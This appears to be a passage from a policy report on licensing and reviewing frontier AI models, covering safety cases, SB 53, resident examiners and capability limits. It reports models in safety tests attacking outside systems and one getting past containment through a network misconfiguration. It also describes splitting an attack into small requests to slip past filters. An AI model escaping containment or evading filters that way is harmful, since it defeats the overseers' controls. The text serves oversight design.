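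The break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed in July, shows that safety tests of AI models can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. A licensing law would require more tests of this kind, so it would need rules for testing models as well as for releasing them.

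A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it can test a new drug on people, usually years before it applies to sell the drug. People who propose an "FDA for AI" often mention only the later decision to allow sales. The AI equivalent of permission to test would be permission to train a very large model, or to test a dangerous one with reduced safeguards.

At that stage the regulator would have only forecasts of what the model could do, and some abilities appear unexpectedly during training. But it could check how well the developer had isolated the model, who could copy the weights and whether staff could shut everything down. Some faults would be easy to find. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the Anthropic models that attacked outside systems had internet access by mistake and had not broken out of their test environment. The OpenAI models got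 past controls the company had relied on, so an inspector would have had to try to break out of the test environment, not just read a description of it, to find that weakness.

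## Hybrid designs: safety cases, outside examiners and staged release

Hybrid designs set fixed requirements for what an inspector can verify with a checklist, such as whether a developer has disconnected its training machines from the internet. They leave the rest to case-by-case judgement, because nobody can write a complete checklist of what a new model might do. The designs differ mainly in who sets the standard, who checks that it is met and who can stop a release.

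### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for reasons why it might be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a company wants to continue training a model that has become good at hacking:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot reach the internet during this training run |
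| Argument | To get out, it would have to pass two separate barriers |
| Evidence | The company's best hacking model attacked each barrier 1,000 times and never got through |
| Doubt | Both barriers may rely on the same settings file, so one mistake could open both |

After 1,000 failed attempts to pass a barrier, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing both is at most 0.3% of 0.3%, or nine in a million, and a model that tried 1,000 times would have less than a 1% chance of getting out. But if whatever opens one barrier also opens the other, the second adds no protection, and the chance over 1,000 attempts could be as high as 95%. The claim is therefore unsupported unless the company can show that the barriers don't share a weakness.

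This doubt is realistic. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) notes that the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September exploited a network misconfiguration.

Under a conformity assessment, the company might pass just by having the two barriers the rules call for. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why two are enough. Unlike risk-benefit approval, a safety case doesn't cover what users would gain from the model.

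### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were on hold. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

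By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. During research, the company relies mainly on containment. Once staff can use a model, the company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by very many customers.

This is staged release that starts earlier than a licence for sale would. Staff use needs its own review because a model that helps engineers may have access to the company's code and its successor's training. Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for its own research. Lorica doubts that this would help, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with a lab's research tools. The requirement would also expose the public to the model first.

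OpenAI's reviews are still internal. The company writes the safety case, judges it and decides whether to proceed, and it loses money if it decides to wait.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines, but the law does not let any state agency block a release.

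*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Detailed rules written now may soon be out of date, but people may be harmed while legislators wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. In return, companies disclose evidence that government bodies can check, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

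Much depends on how California implements the law. Singer and colleagues ask which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Detail matters because nobody can check a vague promise. Almost any testing would satisfy a promise to test models "thoroughly", but if a company promises 200 attempts with named tools before each release, an official can ask for the results.

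The frameworks resemble those under the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk levels for the same four dangers as the Code. The frameworks also share the Code's main weakness, which is that a company can set itself a low standard and comply by meeting it.

In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the US Senate for stricter rules, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Under its proposal, the government would set binding standards, and independent auditors would examine models before a company releases them or uses them internally. Senate negotiators were already discussing a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas the coalition wants states to remain free to go further than Congress.

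Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model and would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The department restricted Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, so such a law would need to specify what evidence the department must show.

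### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal government take over standard-setting from developers by sorting models into hazard levels and setting the safeguards for each. It bases this approach on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that set precautions for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The document, which names no author, appeared on the Washington Sun's website in November.

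The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

Six months is ambitious. Biosafety levels work because scientists know a good deal about how particular germs spread and how ill they make people. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's test scores relate to real attacks, so the first scale would involve a lot of guesswork. It would still improve on company frameworks, because two models with the same results would need the same safeguards.

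Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a model was still in training. PIP was able to hide its unapproved gel because inspectors announced their visits in advance, and hiding it would have been harder with an examiner in the building every day.

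The document says examiners would make sure companies follow the standards, but doesn't say whether they could halt training or a release if they found a problem. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties, though the document discusses these mainly for military AI. Penalties after a disaster are a poor substitute for letting examiners prevent it, particularly if the company couldn't pay for the damage.

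### Outside assessors for Order 14409

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the June order's voluntary review but change who does the checking. Under the order, the director of the NSA sets the capability threshold and decides which models cross it, and no outside expert is in a position to notice if the agency makes a mistake.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and people who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

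This would make the assessors independent of developers, but less independent of the government. The centres already work for the agencies that set the benchmark, and one of those agencies, the NSA, is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the centres. An assessor might hesitate to tell such an important client that its threshold was wrong.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the public does. The choice of partners matters for staged release because the first users determine what the first stage can reveal. A bank and a power company would test different things, and partners chosen for their good relations with the developer or the government might not test thoroughly.

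| Design | Who sets the bar | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| SB 53 | The developer, in its published framework | State officials, from what companies disclose | Only the developer |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Not stated |
| Federation of American Scientists | The NSA for models, NIST for trusted partners | Federally funded research centres | Only the developer, because the review stays voluntary |

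None of the four clearly gives an outside body the power to stop a release. As Carpenter and Ezell argued, testing without that power is much weaker, because a company can ignore a bad result.

### Capability limits and perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is also a hybrid. Developers would agree on capability limits in advance, and someone would judge case by case whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for it to go beyond one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, so several developers need to adopt the same rules. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open where the limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

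One of OpenAI's suggested measures is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Testers look at the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If the model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

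Developers can measure perplexity at any point in training, and unlike a count of calculations, it reflects better training methods. They can compare their results if they all use the same text and count words the same way.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

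Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the capability limit could therefore use more reinforcement learning to keep increasing the model's abilities without changing its perplexity. Cheating would also be easier than in most product tests, such as drug trials, because the developer would only have to make its product look worse than it is, rather than better. It could, for example, train the model to be less certain about the kind of text in the test.

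Kaplan's objection is sound whatever the motive, although Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any shared limit. OpenAI doesn't propose relying on perplexity alone, and perplexity could be useful as an early signal that a model needs a closer look. But a limit on hacking ability should depend on tests of hacking, carried out by someone who gains nothing from a low score.

### One model and its update under three regimes

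Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model called Larch, mostly to programmers. All numbers in this example are invented. In a standard test, Larch breaks into a simulated corporate network in 4 of 200 attempts, or 2%. The company's filters block requests for help with attacks.

Four months later, the company trains Larch on more programming tasks. The updated model saves customers time, but it also breaks into the network in 16 of 200 attempts, or 8%, which nobody intended. The filters also turn out to miss attacks that are split into small requests that each look harmless. This flaw mattered less when the model was worse at hacking.

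Under conformity-based approval, the rules require a success rate below 10% in the network test, filters that block 95% of a fixed set of malicious requests, and secure storage of the weights. An examiner takes a month to check each version, and both pass. The update goes on sale with the flaw because no requirement covers split requests. Someone could add such a requirement after an attack, which would help with the next model.

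Under risk-benefit approval, the company tells the agency that Larch is meant to help businesses write software. It runs a trial with programmers to show the benefit, and the agency approves the model after nine months. For the update, the agency has to compare the extra time saved with the extra risk of attacks. Its experts look closely enough to find the flaw, but their review also takes nine months, and by then the company has a newer version. Two panels with the same evidence might also disagree about how much the hacking risk matters.

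Under the hybrid design, the government's scale puts any model with a success rate above 5% in its second hazard level. The first version is below 5%, so it needs only the one-month checklist. The update is above 5%, so the company must write a safety case, in which it argues that the filters prevent useful help with attacks. A resident examiner gets past the filters by splitting an attack into 30 requests. The company changes the filters to consider whole conversations, and the examiner can no longer get through. The update then goes to 300 vetted customers for a month before everyone else gets it. The whole process takes three months.

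The hybrid can use a lower limit, 5% instead of 10%, because a model that crosses it is examined more closely instead of being refused. Most of the review effort also goes to the version that changed in an important way. An update that left the hacking score at 2% would have passed review in a month, much as a change plan lets a medical device company release routine updates quickly.

The last stage works only because the company hosts Larch and can take the update back if the 300 customers find a problem.

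### How the answer depends on the size of a disaster

We can use the rule for stents and implants to compare the three regimes. Testing is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the benefit people lose by waiting. A legislator has to apply the rule to updates in general, before knowing which ones have a dangerous flaw.

Assume that 1% of updates have a flaw that would lead to a disaster if nobody found it, and that each month of delay costs users $100 million because they have to keep using the old version. Assume also that the regimes perform as follows:

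| Regime | Delay | Cost of delay | Share of dangerous flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 1 month | $100 million | 20% |
| Hybrid | 3 months | $300 million | 50% |
| Risk-benefit | 9 months | $900 million | 60% |

If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the hybrid review prevents 0.01 × 0.50 × $100 billion = $500 million of harm per update on average. The delay costs $300 million, so the review is worth $200 million more than it costs. The same calculation for other disasters gives very different answers:

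| Cost of a disaster | Conformity | Hybrid | Risk-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$98 million | −$295 million | −$894 million |
| $10 billion | −$80 million | −$250 million | −$840 million |
| $100 billion | +$100 million | +$200 million | −$300 million |
| $1 trillion | +$1.9 billion | +$4.7 billion | +$5.1 billion |

For disasters that would cost less than $50 billion, none of the reviews is worth the delay. Conformity is best only in the narrow range between $50 billion and about $67 billion, and the hybrid is best from there to about $600 billion. Above that, the slowest review is best because the extra flaws it finds justify another six months of delay.

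The $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's bill matches the smallest disaster in the table. For a disaster of that size, even the one-month check would be worthwhile only if more than half of all updates had a dangerous flaw. But the table counts only disasters, and a check may also prevent many smaller harms.

The probability that an update is dangerous matters as much as the size of the disaster it could cause. The results are the same whether 0.1% of updates are dangerous and a disaster costs $1 trillion, or 1% are dangerous and a disaster costs $100 billion. Nobody has good data on either number, so reasonable people can support opposite policies without disagreeing about anything they could check.

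A single approval procedure for every model will be too slow for some and too lax for others, so it is sensible to sort models by hazard level. A quick check is enough for a model that could at worst cause a small disaster, but a long review can be worth the delay if a model might cause an enormous one.

A hybrid design is worth its extra delay only if its examiners are good. The example assumes that they find half of the dangerous flaws, which is another reason the hybrid does well. If they found 30%, it would only break even on a $100 billion disaster, and the one-month checklist would be the better choice.

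### Too few examiners

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on certified assessors and evaluation methods that don't yet exist. It says the blueprint "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

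Europe's experience with medical devices shows the risk of imposing strict rules before there are enough examiners to apply them. But notified bodies handle thousands of files a year, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than device makers. Suppose six developers each produce five versions a year that need a full review, and each review takes four examiners three months. Those 30 reviews would take 30 full-time examiners. A government can find 30 people if it pays them well enough, though each could probably earn more at a developer.

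The government would need more examiners as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to build. With 60 such developers instead of six, it would need 300. It would avoid some of the backlog seen in Europe if it started with the highest hazard level and added lower levels as it trained more examiners.

OpenAI supports two California bills that could help outside examination: SB 813, on a system for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Developers can also give outsiders more access now. According to Lorica, Anthropic has given METR researchers access similar to its employees'. Such access lets evaluators learn how a frontier developer works, but the company can end it at any time.

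### Who pays the examiners

Private testing firms could grow faster than a government agency, but developers would probably pay them, which would create the same conflict of interest that notified bodies have. Lorica compares such firms to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and many risky ones got top grades.

Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation known for testing the safety of electrical products. But manufacturers pay for its tests too, so the source of the money can't be the whole problem. Fire insurers supported the organisation in its early years, and they had a strong reason to want strict tests because they lost money when an approved product burned down a building.

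AI has no equivalent yet. Insurers could fill that role if developers had to carry insurance, but Lorica points out that insurers would have little historical data for setting prices. No insurer could afford to pay for the largest disasters, either.

A simpler solution is for the government to collect a fee from every frontier developer and choose the examiner itself. Developers could not then shop around for a lenient examiner, and the examiner would lose nothing by failing a model.

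Resident government examiners avoid the payment problem but have others. Someone who works at a company for years may come to see its problems as the company does, and may hope for a job there. The pool of experts is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to the California emergency services office. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but examiners should have to wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. Moving examiners between companies every year or two would also help, and would let them compare how developers work.

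### False assurance

An inadequate safety review can make things worse if it misses a model's risks and people trust the model more because of it. In 2025, METR published a template that companies can adapt for their frameworks under the EU's Code and SB 53. METR says it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore fill in the template, complete much of the required paperwork and still have a dangerous model.

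Safety cases carry a similar risk because the author starts from the conclusion. A developer that wants to release a model will look for evidence that it is safe and may stop once the argument sounds convincing. A weak assumption, such as the shared settings file, can also be harder to spot in a long document full of test results than in a short one.

Regulators can reduce this risk by giving examiners time to try to disprove the safety case instead of only reading it, and by judging examiners partly on the flaws they find. They could also test examiners with planted flaws. For example, a developer's security team could secretly weaken one filter in a test copy of a model. If the examiners missed it, the regulator would learn that their approval was unreliable before relying on it for a real release.
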